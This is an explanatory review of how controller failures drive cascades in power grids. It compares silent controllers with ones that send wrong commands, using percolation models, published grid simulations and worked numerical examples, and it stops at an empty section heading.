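# Wrong commands versus silence: how controller failures drive cascades in power grids and other cyber-physical networks

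## What is the difference between a controller that goes silent and one that acts wrongly?

An electric power grid carries electricity from generators to consumers over a network of high-voltage lines, while control equipment keeps supply and demand in balance from second to second. When one part of a grid fails, the rest has to take over its work, and sometimes it cannot. A cascade, or cascading failure, is a sequence of failures in which each raises the chance of the next. The cascade of August 14, 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand across eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

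Controllers are the devices, programs and people that send commands to equipment in a grid or other infrastructure. They can contribute to a cascade through silent failure (also called passive loss of control), in which a controller stops sending commands or data, or through active misoperation, in which it keeps sending commands but some are wrong because of error, bad data or attack. The distinction applies to a relay in a substation, a human operator, and an AI system that sends instructions to many plants at once. It matters because the best-known mathematical model of cascades in linked infrastructures includes only silent failures.

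### The grid and its control loops

The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, explains that storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, so generators have to produce power at the moment consumers use it. The generators in each interconnected North American grid run in step at 60 cycles per second. If generation falls short of demand, this frequency drops. If it drops far enough, relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid.

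Power lines can carry only a limited current because current heats them. The heat grows with the square of the current, so 20 percent more current means 44 percent more heat. A hot line stretches and sags, and it short-circuits if it touches a tree. Each line therefore has a thermal rating, and often a higher emergency rating that applies only for a set time, such as two or four hours. Operators can't direct electricity along a chosen line because it spreads over every available path from generators to consumers, so a change in one place shifts the load on lines elsewhere.

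A relay protects a power line by measuring quantities such as current and voltage. When they pass its settings, it trips the line, meaning it orders a circuit breaker to open and take the line out of service. Since many faults are brief, relays often reconnect the line after a short delay and trip it for good only if the fault is still there.

A relay is one example of a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, divides such a loop into a sensor that measures something, a controller that compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and works out a command, and an actuator, such as a valve or a breaker, that carries the command out. Some loops sit inside one machine, such as a generator's governor, which measures the speed of the shaft and adjusts the steam within a fraction of a second. Others run through a control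 centre, where automatic generation control adjusts the output of many plants. The control centre's main software is the energy management system. According to the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), operators use it to monitor the grid in real time, predict its future state and control lines and generators.

### How an overload spreads, and what N-1 security covers

Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, supply a city that needs 240. Each carries 80. A tree falls on one of them, and the other two now carry 120 each. They heat up until one sags and short-circuits or its relay disconnects it. The last line then has to carry all 240 and fails too. The city loses all its power, although the tree damaged only one line. Real lines differ in length and resistance and share the load unevenly, but overloads spread in the same way.

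The standard defence is N-1 security, which means operators run the grid so that the loss of any single component overloads nothing else. If the city needs only 180 megawatts, each of the three lines carries 60, and after one loss the remaining two carry 90 each, which is within their limits. A second loss would put all 180 on the last line and overload it. Under the rules that FERC staff describe, operators have at most 30 minutes after the first loss to make the grid able to withstand the next worst single loss. Operators run most areas to withstand two or more simultaneous losses.

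Preparing for much more than that is hard. In a grid model with 10,000 components, checking every single loss takes 10,000 simulations, and checking every sequence of three takes about a trillion. Large blackouts can involve tens or hundreds of events. Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues (2008) made this point for a task force of the engineers' association IEEE in *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis in electric power transmission systems*. They also noted that commercial programs for stability analysis often left out protection equipment altogether, so their users in effect assumed that protection, control and human supervision always work as expected.

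The three lines show why that assumption matters. If the control centre goes silent while the city draws 180 megawatts, the lines go on carrying 60 each, and nothing happens until demand changes or something else breaks. If the control centre wrongly orders two breakers to open, the third line immediately has to carry all 180. N-1 security offers no protection, since it covers the loss of one component and the wrong command removed two. This example was built to make the contrast clear, and it doesn't show how often a wrong command, or silence, would do such damage in a grid with thousands of lines.

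### The standard model of linked networks

Physicists who study cascades mostly use abstract models that leave out power lines and megawatts. In a percolation model, they delete the failed nodes of a network and measure the largest part that is still connected. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) extended this method from one network to two that depend on each other. Network A might be power stations, and network B the computers that control the stations and get electricity from them.

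Both networks have the same number of nodes. In the simplest case, both are Erdős–Rényi random graphs, in which links connect nodes at random and a node has $k$ links on average. Each node in A has one partner in B, and if either partner fails, so does the other. The cascade then runs as follows.

1. Delete a random fraction $1-p$ of the nodes in A, with all their links, and delete their partners in B.
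2. Network A has now broken into clusters. Keep the largest one (the giant component) and delete every node outside it, again with its partner in B.
3. These deletions break up network B. Keep its giant component and delete everything else, with the partners in A.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a full round deletes nothing.

What remains is the mutual giant component, a set of nodes that hang together in both networks. Call its share of all nodes $P_\infty$. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, found a compact equation for it that covers any number $n$ of such networks:

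$$P_\infty = p\,\left[1-e^{-kP_\infty}\right]^n$$

The factor $p$ is the probability that a node escapes the initial deletion. To survive, the node must also have at least one link into the surviving component. The number of such links is random with mean $kP_\infty$, so the chance of having none is $e^{-kP_\infty}$ and the chance of having at least one is $1-e^{-kP_\infty}$. This last term is raised to the power $n$ because the node needs such a link in each of the $n$ networks.

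The threshold follows by writing $x = kP_\infty$ and solving for $p$. For a single network, $p = x/[k(1-e^{-x})]$. The smallest value of this expression is $1/k$, and it occurs as $x$ goes to zero, so the giant component shrinks smoothly to nothing as more nodes go. For two networks, $p = x/[k(1-e^{-x})^2]$. This has its minimum where $e^x = 1+2x$, at $x \approx 1.2564$, and the minimum is

$$p_c \approx \frac{2.4554}{k}.$$

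Below this value of $p$, the only solution is $P_\infty = 0$. Just above it, the component still holds a share $1.2564/k$ of all nodes. The component therefore drops from this share straight to zero, whereas in a single network it shrinks gradually to zero.

With $k = 4$, a single network keeps a giant component as long as the initial deletion removes less than 75 percent of its nodes. For two linked networks, the limit is about 39 percent. Solving the equations for two sizes of initial failure shows how sharp the transition is.

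| Nodes deleted at the start ($k=4$) | Surviving share, single network | Surviving share, two linked networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 65 percent | 56 percent |
| 40 percent | 53 percent | 0 |

In the 30 percent case, the pair goes from 70 percent of nodes to 65, 59 and 57 percent in the first three stages and settles near 56. Close to the threshold, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows a different pattern in simulations with 128,000 nodes. Each stage removes little during a long plateau, and then the network suddenly falls to zero. Adding networks makes collapse easier to trigger. For three networks, the equation of Gao and colleagues gives a threshold of about $3.09/k$, so with $k = 4$ the loss of 23 percent of nodes is enough.

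Weaker dependence between the networks makes the collapse less abrupt. Havlin and colleagues review a version of the model in which only some nodes need a partner, as when some servers have emergency power. The collapse is still abrupt when 80 percent of nodes are dependent, but at 10 percent it is gradual, much as in a single network. They also illustrate the full model on a map of Italy, which had a nationwide blackout in September 2003. One failed power station switches off four servers, three more servers lose their connection, and the damage spreads until more than half the system is down. The example simply pairs each server with the nearest power station, so it is better read as an illustration of the model than as a reconstruction of the blackout.

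### What deletion leaves out

The most important assumption here is that a failed node disappears with all its links (step 1). After that, it can harm other nodes only by its absence. It can't order a breaker to open, raise a generator's output or report a false measurement. The surviving set at each stage is a subset of the previous one, and no term in the equation represents a message from a failed node. Engineers define cascades more broadly. Baldick and colleagues include in the chain devices that react incorrectly to earlier events and operators who take inappropriate actions or fail to act.

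Deletion also probably overstates the harm from silent controllers. In the model a power station shuts down the moment its computer fails, whereas a real one has some fallback behaviour, such as holding its last setting or switching to local control. The model also leaves out the harm from misoperating controllers entirely. These two errors bias the result in opposite directions, so the figure of 0.61 is neither an estimate of how many controllers a real grid can lose nor a lower bound on the damage from wrong commands.

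Later models fixed other flaws but mostly kept this one. Zhang and Yağan (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems*, objected that the giant-component rule suits communication networks but not power flow. A piece of a grid that separates from the rest can survive as an island, and operators sometimes split a grid on purpose to stop a cascade. Zhang and Yağan gave each power node a load and some spare capacity, and divided a failed node's load equally among the survivors. The collapse was still abrupt. In their model, each power node still fails when its one partner in the communication network fails, and a failed node never recovers or sends anything. Islam, Lin and colleagues, in *Cyber-physical cascading failure and resilience of power grid*, found that models across the field commonly assume that when a node fails, its counterpart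 in the other network fails instantly. A few of the studies they reviewed instead make the second failure probabilistic or let it depend on how late the data arrive.

### The ways a controller can fail

Computer scientists have a finer vocabulary for this than network theorists do. The failures below run from the most limited behaviour to the least.

| Failure | What the controller sends | Example in a grid |
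|---|---|---|
| Crash | Nothing, from some moment on | A control server stops and set points no longer go out |
| Omission | Some messages, with others missing | One plant never receives its order to reduce output |
| Delay | The right message, too late | An order to relieve a line arrives after the line has tripped |
| Stale output | An old value, over and over | A plant keeps receiving the set point for last night's demand |
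| Wrong output | A message on time with the wrong content | The breaker of a healthy line receives an order to open |
| Byzantine fault | Anything at all, including different false messages to different recipients | One control area receives a report of surplus power and its neighbour a report of shortage |

Crashes and omissions are silent failures, while wrong output and Byzantine faults are active misoperation. Delay and stale output fall between the two. A late command has the same effect as silence until it arrives, and by then the grid may have changed enough to make the command wrong. A stale set point does no harm while demand stays flat, but it becomes more wrong as demand changes.

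A silent controller is also easier to detect than one that acts wrongly. In *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems*, Treaster compares two models of failure. In the fail-stop model, a failed computer stops sending messages and every other computer detects this automatically. In the Byzantine model, failed computers keep taking part, may collude, and give the others no automatic sign that anything is wrong. The usual monitor is a heartbeat, a regular message confirming that a machine is still running. Heartbeats stop when a controller crashes, but they can continue normally while it computes wrong commands. The remedy for wrong commands is to have several copies vote on the right answer, which requires far more communication.

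Safety engineers, who start from accidents, make a similar division. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards before a system goes into service, the analyst checks each command a controller can give for four kinds of danger. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists them: a necessary command that the controller doesn't give, an unsafe command that it does give, a command that comes too early or too late, and one that stops too soon or lasts too long. Only the missing command is clearly a case of silence, but the list doesn't show which kind does more damage.

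### Where wrong commands come from

A controller can produce wrong output for three reasons. The simplest is a fault in the controller itself, such as a software bug, a broken part or a wrong relay setting. The fault is confined to that controller, so an independent second controller with the same measurements will usually produce a different output, and the mismatch is a warning that something is wrong.

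A sound controller can also issue wrong commands because its data are false. Every controller works from some model of the process it controls, and Thomas notes that accidents often occur when that model is incorrect. If the measurements show a line at half its true load, a flawless program may send more power through it. A second copy of the program with the same measurements would do the same, and a self-test would find nothing to repair. False data can also mislead human operators, and NIST lists false information that leads them to take harmful actions as a possible incident, separately from blocked or delayed data and from unauthorized changes to commands. Leveson writes in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can result from unsafe interactions among components even when none of them has failed.

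The last source of wrong commands is an attacker who uses the controller. The hardware, software and measurements may all be sound, and the commands may be ones that the equipment accepts every day. A breaker opens the same way whether the command comes from a bug, a misled operator or an intruder, but an attacker can choose which breakers to open and when. A grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs of lines, and a malfunction that opens two lines at random will rarely hit a pair whose joint loss overloads a third. Someone who knows the grid can look for such a pair and wait until the lines are already close to their limits.

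## What happens to a grid when its controllers go silent?

A power grid can run for some time without its control centre because governors and relays act on local measurements. But when communication fails, operators can no longer see or control the affected area.

Nobody can cut off the controllers of a working grid to measure the damage, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. Their results differ a lot, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what a power station or substation does once the commands stop.

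### Why more communication can make a grid safer

In the percolation model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a power node fails whenever its communication node fails, so every link between the two networks adds risk. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, tested this conclusion on a model of the Polish transmission grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. They built a communication network with almost the same layout as the grid, put a control centre at its most central node, and connected a share $q$ of the power nodes to it. At $q=0$ the grid has no central control, and at $q=1$ the control centre starts out in contact with every node. Each trial began with the random failure of 5 percent of the power nodes, about 119 of them. Robustness was the share of 1,000 trials in which the grid still served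 more than half its demand after the cascade.

In each round, the simulation calculates the flow on every line, balances supply and demand in any part that has split off, lets the control centre act, and trips the most overloaded line. It stops when nothing is overloaded or 30 simulated minutes have passed. Once a minute, the control centre gathers measurements from the nodes it can reach and picks the cuts in generation and demand that minimise

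$$(\text{demand disconnected}) + 100 \times (\text{overload that remains}).$$

At a node $i$ that it can't reach, the changes in generation $G$ and demand $D$ have to be zero:

$$\Delta G_i = 0, \qquad \Delta D_i = 0.$$

A node that loses contact stays in the grid and runs on local control. Korkali and colleagues ran three variants of this model, and only one adds a harsher consequence for losing contact.

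| Model | What a local power failure does to the communication node | What happens in the grid when a communication node fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Nothing, because its battery never runs out | Does not arise | More robust |
| Intermediate | It fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost | The control centre loses contact with that power node, and with any others it reached through it | More robust, but less so than Ideal |
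| Vulnerable | It always fails | Generators and loads at that node trip at once | Less robust |
| Percolation | It always fails | The power node loses its links | Less robust |

Coupling helps in the Ideal and Intermediate variants because each connected node gives the control centre another place to relieve an overloaded line before it trips. If the connection breaks, the control centre loses that option, but the node is unharmed. In the Vulnerable variant, the connection also spreads damage, because a power failure takes out the communication node, which then trips the generators and loads beside it. The percolation model includes this damage but not the benefit, since its communication network never relieves an overload. Korkali and colleagues also rearranged the grid into four other layouts, including a square lattice and a random graph. In all four, full coupling helped in the Intermediate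 variant and hurt in the percolation model.

The study calls the Vulnerable variant unrealistic because communication equipment in substations almost always has batteries, and a power node doesn't fail at the moment its communication node does. The harm in that variant also depends on how it is measured. An earlier version of the study, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), also reports the average share of demand served, and by that measure coupling made the Vulnerable grid only slightly worse. This is probably because central control still prevented some overloads while the bad fallback behaviour added failures.

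All these benefits come from a control centre that always computes the best available command from correct measurements. The experiment therefore measures what a grid loses when good control disappears, but doesn't test whether the same connections would still be worth having if some commands were wrong.

### Hold the last setting, or trip everything?

Engineers have to decide in advance whether a device that stops receiving commands will hold its last setting, switch to local control, or disconnect. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) makes the pessimistic assumption that a power node fails once it loses its controller. The paper studies grids under stress, where rapid changes in frequency can make local protection trip a generator that has lost its controller. With a simple scheme for disconnecting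 customers, the paper's randomly generated grids could not survive an initial failure of more than 10 percent of the network.

A year later, two of the three dropped this assumption. Parandehgheibi, Turitsyn and Modiano (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Communication Loss on the Power Grid*, worked out what a cut-off area would actually do. Their emergency controller chooses generation, demand and the lines to open so that the grid serves as much demand as possible, with every line and the frequency within limits. In a cut-off area it can choose almost nothing. A generator there that holds its last setting follows the rule

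$$P_i = P_i^{\text{last}} - \alpha_i\,(\omega - \omega_s),$$

where $P_i^{\text{last}}$ is its setting when contact broke off, $\omega$ is the frequency, $\omega_s$ is the normal frequency, and $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the generator responds. If the frequency falls below normal, the bracket is negative and output rises.

The area is stable if this response alone balances supply and demand without overloading a line or pushing the frequency out of range. If it isn't, the control centre has to separate the area from the rest of the grid by opening the lines at the area's border, which the centre can still do from its own side. Relays inside the separated area then keep tripping equipment until the rest is in balance.

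The researchers tested this on data from the Italian grid, with 310 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet), 113 generators and 97 loads. In one scenario, the loss of 10 power nodes left 6 percent of demand unserved with full communication and 23 percent when part of the grid was cut off from communication. This is a single striking case rather than an average, but it shows that losing communication can almost quadruple the damage from the same disturbance.

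Stability explained most of the difference. The grid served nearly as much demand as with full communication when every cut-off area could stabilise itself, but much less when at least one could not. It also served less when the cut-off nodes formed large connected areas than when the same number were scattered around the grid. Communication mattered more when more generators had failed at the start. Parandehgheibi and colleagues concluded that the node-by-node failure rule of the percolation models doesn't fit a power grid.

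They then compared two fallback behaviours. Under the first, all cut-off nodes hold their last setting. Under the second, they all trip, so the generators there produce nothing and the customers receive nothing, though power can still pass through the area's lines. Holding served more demand in most scenarios, by 7 percent on average. Tripping did better in some, by an average of 8 percent, and these scenarios became more common as more nodes failed or were cut off.

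Switching off a whole area can sometimes keep more demand supplied than leaving it on. Suppose a disturbance leaves a town with one supply line that can carry at most 100 megawatts. The town draws 120, and a village beyond it draws another 60 through the town's substation. If the town's load stays at its last setting, the line is overloaded even after the control centre switches off the whole village. The town then has to be disconnected, and both places lose power, 180 megawatts in all. If the town's load trips instead, its 120 megawatts are lost, but the line can still carry the village's 60.

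The two averages give a rough break-even point. If tripping does better in a share $x$ of scenarios and there are no ties, the average advantage of holding is $7(1-x) - 8x = 7 - 15x$ percent, which is positive when $x$ is below about 47 percent. Holding is therefore the better default for small disturbances, but the case for it weakens as disturbances grow. A device that has just lost contact cannot easily tell whether a disturbance is small or large, because it can measure only the voltage, current and frequency at its own location.

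### One line out and six silent nodes

*Modeling and Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Power Systems* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard IEEE 57-bus test grid, which is small enough to follow the damage line by line. Each bus has a cyber node, which represents the automation system of a substation or power plant, and the cyber nodes are linked to one control centre. When a cyber node fails, its bus keeps running, but the control centre can no longer see the bus or change its generation or demand. The control centre also can't see a line if it has lost sight of the buses at both ends.

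In all three of their detailed scenarios, the same power line is out of service, so a second line is due to carry 8.98 megavolt-amperes, above its limit of 6.07. (A megavolt-ampere is roughly a megawatt.) The scenarios differ in how many cyber nodes have failed.

| Failed cyber nodes | Load lost, megawatts | Load lost, share of total | Edges lost, share of total | Power lines among the lost edges |
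|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 1 of 1 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.0009 | 0.028 | 1 of 7 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 0.0018 | 0.184 | 5 of 46 |

With no cyber failures, the control centre sees the overload and shifts production between generators, and nobody loses power. In the next scenario, a single failure cuts the control centre off from a plant that supplies about a third of the grid's power. The centre still sees the overload, but it can't adjust that plant, so it has to disconnect 1.17 megawatts of demand elsewhere. With six failures, the control centre can't see the overloaded line, so nobody acts. The line trips, and three more lines the centre can't see fail one after another. Two buses are separated from the main grid, and the 2.3 megawatts of demand on one of them is lost.

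Edge losses are much larger than load losses, reaching 18 percent of all edges in the last scenario, mostly because of what Guo and colleagues count as an edge. They include communication links and the links between cyber nodes and buses, and a failed cyber node loses all of its links by definition. According to their network data, only 5 of the 46 lost edges are power lines, and one of those was out from the start. With one failed cyber node, no further power line fails. Load loss better reflects what customers would experience, and here it stays below 0.2 percent.

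The damage jumps when enough nodes fail. Guo and colleagues deleted cyber nodes one at a time, starting with those with the most links, and averaged the load loss over all outages of a single power line. The average rose suddenly at 5 of the 57 nodes and again at 21. They attribute the first jump to overloads that the control centre can't see, and the second to separated parts of the grid that nobody can balance. Connecting each bus to two cyber nodes instead of one moved the first jump from 5 to 11. The second jump is probably partly due to the model, which keeps generators at cut-off buses at a fixed output. In the Italian study, generators in the same position still respond to the frequency, so some of the separated areas would survive.

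The paper also concludes that the grid is more vulnerable to "malicious attacks" than to random failures. In this study, an attacker chooses which cyber nodes to delete, and the deleted nodes stop sending messages. The attacker does not send false measurements or order healthy breakers to open. Targeted deletions do more damage than random ones mainly because a few highly connected nodes relay the messages of many others.

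### Silence costs more as a cascade grows

In these studies communication matters most when the grid is already in trouble. Wei, Lu and colleagues, in *How Can Cyber-Physical Interdependence Affect the Mitigation of Cascading Power Failure?*, put this into a formula. After $k$ lines have failed, the control centre can stop the cascade only if its messages have a working route and arrive before the next line trips:

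$$P(\text{stop after } k \text{ failures}) = P(\text{a route exists}) \times P(\text{delay} < \text{time to the next failure}).$$

Early in a cascade, almost all communication nodes still have power, so the first factor is close to one and only speed matters. Later, power failures shut down some nodes, and the first factor drops. In simulations on a 118-bus test grid, the demand served after 4 line failures was almost the same whether or not the communication nodes depended on the grid for power. After 20 failures, the gap between the best and worst cases had grown to 300 megawatts.

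The worst case was when the control centre had no information about which nodes had gone silent. It chose the best places to disconnect demand as if its whole network were intact, so some of its orders went to nodes that could no longer receive them. When it accounted for the silent nodes, it chose from the places it could still reach and stopped more cascades. Operators can therefore avoid some of the harm if they learn quickly which nodes are silent.

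Most of the simulations so far use a simplified power flow calculation that ignores voltage problems, and none of them tracks how generators swing after a shock. Gharebaghi, Chaudhuri and colleagues modeled both in *Dynamic Modeling and Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, and gave communication nodes batteries that run down over time. They ran 500 cascades on the 118-bus grid, each starting with two failed nodes, and 500 on the Polish grid, each starting with three. The table shows the reduction in average loss of demand, in percentage points, with central control compared to without it.

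| Communication network | 118-bus grid | Polish grid |
|---|---|---|
| Bare minimum of links | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Some spare links | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| Never fails | 19.4 | 7.7 |

On the Polish grid, a fragile communication network removed about nine-tenths of the benefit of central control. But the grid was still no worse off on average than with no central control, which agrees with the Ideal and Intermediate results of Korkali and colleagues on the same grid.

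Two assumptions make silence very damaging in this model. A battery lasts only 10 seconds after its bus fails completely, and at most about 160 seconds after a partial loss of demand. The controller also works only in parts of the grid where it can reach every node, so one silent node disables central control for its whole island. Gharebaghi and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that commands would probably work less well if they reached only some of their targets. Korkali and colleagues let their control centre use whatever nodes it could still reach, and silence did less damage.

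### What the models of 2025 and 2026 change

Recent work mostly keeps the silent node in the grid and adds detail about partial failures. In *Robustness Assessment of Cyber-Physical Power Systems Considering Cyber Network Performance* (2025), by Gao, Shao and colleagues, a power node that loses contact goes on executing the last instruction it received. The risk to nearby lines increases, however, because no one is monitoring them. If a line has a failure rate $\gamma$ of its own, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one silent node monitors it, its total failure rate is

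$$\lambda = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\mu.$$

The parameter $\mu$ measures how much the line depends on that node. Silence has no effect at $\mu=0$ and makes the line certain to fail at $\mu=1$, which is close to the deletion rule of the percolation model. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and the default $\mu = 0.5$, silence raises the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.55. On the 118-bus grid, lowering $\mu$ from 1 to 0.5 made the system more robust, as expected. Because the default was chosen for the simulation and not measured, the result confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

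Researchers are also paying more attention to delay. In *Cascading failure simulation of cyber-physical power systems*, Zhang, Zhang and Bonjesi (2026) simulate the queues that measurements and commands pass through on their way to and from the control centre. They report that queuing creates serious cascade risks that conventional simulations miss. This fits the second factor in Wei and colleagues' formula, because a cascade generates a burst of messages just when a late command is most likely to be useless.

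*Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) models equipment that can run at reduced capacity as well as fail, and warns that models based on network layout alone can mislead. In *Impact of Communication Link Overload on Power Flow and Data Transmission*, however, power nodes still fail along with the communication nodes they are coupled to. Ghasemi and de Meer, in *Robustness of interdependent power grid and communication networks to cascading failures*, treat the effect of losing control on the grid as an open assumption and offer a weak and a strong version of it.

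Models can also represent silence in different ways. *A Learning-Driven Stochastic Hybrid System Framework for Detecting Unobservable Contingencies* (2025) represents a lost message by setting the control input to zero, and a faulty controller by multiplying the input by a wrong factor. Zero input can differ from holding the last setting. If a generator's last order was to add 50 megawatts to its normal output, it drops the extra 50 under zero input but keeps them if it holds the last setting. Two models of the same communication failure can therefore start from different power flows.

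### When silence does harm

If devices hold their settings, silence does no harm until demand changes or something else fails, as in the earlier three-line example. Even then, local control may be enough, as it was for the stable areas in the Italian simulations. Silence becomes dangerous when the disturbance is too large for local control and operators can't see or adjust the overloaded equipment.

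If equipment is set to disconnect when it loses communication, a communication failure can start a cascade without an outside disturbance. Suppose a failure cuts off ten plants of 200 megawatts each. The grid loses 2,000 megawatts at once if they all trip and nothing if they all hold. N-1 security covers the loss of one such plant, so losing all ten is a larger disturbance than the grid was prepared for. The percolation models could be right about a real grid mainly in this respect, which depends on a setting that engineers choose.

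It is harder to say how often silence coincides with a disturbance. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026), a systematic review, notes that studies of communication failure and lost visibility treat failures as independent random events and leave out cases where the grid and its communications deteriorate together. Storms and earthquakes can damage both. Suppose an area is out of contact 1 percent of the time and under serious stress 1 percent of the time. If the two are independent, they overlap for less than one hour a year. If half of the silent hours fall during stress, the overlap is about 44 hours a year.

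## What do models find when they compare wrong commands with silence?

To compare silence and a wrong command with numbers, suppose an area uses 200 megawatts. Its plants make 80, and it imports the other 120 over three equal lines that can carry 50 each. One controller sets the output of the local plants.

| Case | Local output, MW | Import needed, MW | Load per line, MW | Demand lost, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
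| Normal operation | 80 | 120 | 40 on three lines | 0 |
| One line fails, controller works | 100 | 100 | 50 on two lines | 0 |
| One line fails, controller is silent | 80 | 120 | 60 on two lines, which trip | 120 |
| No line fails, controller cuts output by 40 | 40 | 160 | 53 on three lines, which trip | 160 |

After a line fault, the other two lines carry 60 megawatts each, which they can sustain only briefly. A working controller uses that time to raise local output by 20 megawatts, which ends the overload. If the controller is silent, the local plants stay at 80 megawatts and the two lines trip one after the other. Even without a line fault, the wrong command causes a larger loss, because it overloads all three lines and leaves the area with only 40 megawatts of local output.

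### The severity ratio

Let $L_w$ be the loss from the wrong command and $L_s$ the loss if a disturbance hits during the silence. The disturbance hits with probability $q$, and otherwise silence costs nothing, so the expected loss under silence is $qL_s$. The severity ratio is

$$R = \frac{L_w}{q\,L_s} = \frac{160}{120\,q} \approx \frac{1.33}{q}.$$

Suppose the three lines together have one fault a year and the controller is silent for ten hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so $q = 10/8760 \approx 0.00114$ and the ratio is about 1,170. The ratio is about 2.7 in a storm with $q = 0.5$, and 1.33 if a fault is certain.

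Timing accounts for almost all of the difference between 1,170 and 1.33. Once a line has failed, silence causes three-quarters as much damage as the wrong command.

The calculation assumes that overloaded lines trip before anyone can reverse the wrong command, and that the local plants keep running after the area separates from the grid. It also assumes that during the silence the plants hold their last setting, demand stays constant, and a line fault is the only possible disturbance. The ratio compares one wrong command with one ten-hour silence, so the two kinds of failure would do the same damage over a year if such silences were 1,170 times as common as such commands.

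The least realistic assumption is probably that the wrong command is a harmful one. A wrong cut of up to 30 megawatts would keep the lines within their limits, and a modest wrong increase would relieve them. If only a share $c$ of wrong commands causes the overload, the ratio becomes

$$R = \frac{c\,L_w}{q\,L_s},$$

and silence is worse whenever $c$ is below $0.75q$. With $c$ at 1 percent, the ratio on a quiet day falls from 1,170 to about 12. In the storm, silence is worse unless more than 37.5 percent of wrong commands are harmful. An attacker who understands the grid can bring $c$ close to one, but a random software error can't be expected to. This version is slightly too kind to wrong commands, since a cut of 20 megawatts does nothing at first but leaves each line carrying almost 47. If a line then fails and nobody corrects the setting, the area loses 140 megawatts instead of 120.

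Spare capacity helps against both silence and wrong commands, but less reliably against wrong commands. If operators always ran the local plants at 100 megawatts, each line would carry 33 megawatts. A single line fault would then be harmless even with a silent controller, and so would the wrong command to cut 40 megawatts. But a controller that can cut 40 megawatts can probably cut 60, which would cause the same blackout again. The reserve needed against silence depends on the faults operators expect, but against wrong commands it depends on how much the controller can change.

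### Both failures in one cascade model

Few researchers have simulated both wrong commands and silence in the same grid model. *Spatio-Temporal Failure Propagation in Cyber-Physical Power Systems* (Boyaci, Narimani and colleagues, 2022) uses the full equations for alternating current, but still deletes the power nodes attached to any part of the communication network that splits off.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *On modeling of electrical cyber-physical systems considering cyber security*, come closest to a direct comparison. They used the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test grid, and divided it into three regions with a control centre each. Information travels over four channels:

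- Channel 1 carries measurements up to the control centre.
- Channel 2 carries commands to generators and loads.
- Channel 3 carries commands to breakers.
- Channel 4 connects the regional control centres, and Wang and colleagues assume that it never fails.

Each line can also open its own breaker over a local channel, and does so at once when it overloads. The control centre then chooses an adjustment $h$, which cuts either generation or demand by 10 percent. It picks the cut with the smaller penalty, weighting lost demand more heavily. Channel 2 delivers the adjustment, so the power $p$ at the chosen nodes becomes $p + h$, and channel 3 delivers an order to reconnect the line. The model then recalculates the flows and repeats the process if any line is still overloaded.

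Each attack changes one of these steps.

| Channel | Working | Blocked | Replayed | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The overloaded line opens | It stays closed | Not modeled | A healthy line opens |
| 1 and 2 | $h = -0.1p$ | $h$ keeps its last value | $h$ has its value from an earlier time $w$ | $h$ has a value that the attacker chose |
| 3 | The line reconnects | It stays open | It returns to its state at time $w$ | Not modeled |

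When data is blocked, the rule as written repeats the last adjustment. If that adjustment was zero, the controller does nothing, which is ordinary silence. If it was a 10 percent cut, the controller makes the same cut again, which is stale output. The paper's step-by-step procedure avoids this on channel 2 by adding nothing when the channel is blocked.

Replayed data can be harmless or even useful. If the grid needed no correction at time $w$, the replay gives $h = 0$ and has the same effect as silence. If the grid needed a 10 percent cut at time $w$, the replay may deliver the right command by chance. An attacker who falsifies data doesn't depend on luck, and Wang and colleagues argue that this makes a larger failure easier to cause.

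The simulation used a false adjustment of 20 percent of the power at each node in one region, twice the size of a normal correction. The IEEE data include no line limits, so Wang and colleagues set each limit at 1.6 times the line's normal load, which means lines start at about 63 percent of capacity. They tested 45 lines as starting points and measured the share of nodes still connected at the end. When there was no attack, more nodes stayed connected with central control than without it.

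The attack results appear only in a plot, which has one set of points for no attack, one for blocked data and one for false data in each region, but no averages. Replay attacks are left out because their effect depends on which moment the attacker recorded. The only conclusion the text draws from the plot is that blocking may lead to a severe failure. It gives no figure for how much worse false data are than blocked data, so the study can't be used as a source for a severity ratio.

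Wang and colleagues also start the blocking after a line has overloaded, but introduce the false data while the grid is running normally. In the three-line example, this amounts to setting $q = 1$ for silence. Even if the two sets of points coincided, false data would be much worse than blocking on an ordinary day, because there would probably be no overload when blocking began.

Two simplifications make the model too optimistic. One balancing node absorbs any mismatch between supply and demand, so a false change of 20 percent can't disturb the frequency. The flow calculation also ignores voltage, and Boyaci and colleagues note that cascade simulations of this kind tend to overestimate how much equipment survives. The first simplification probably understates the harm from false data more than the harm from blocking, because false data directly create a mismatch.

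### Models that include both but don't separate them

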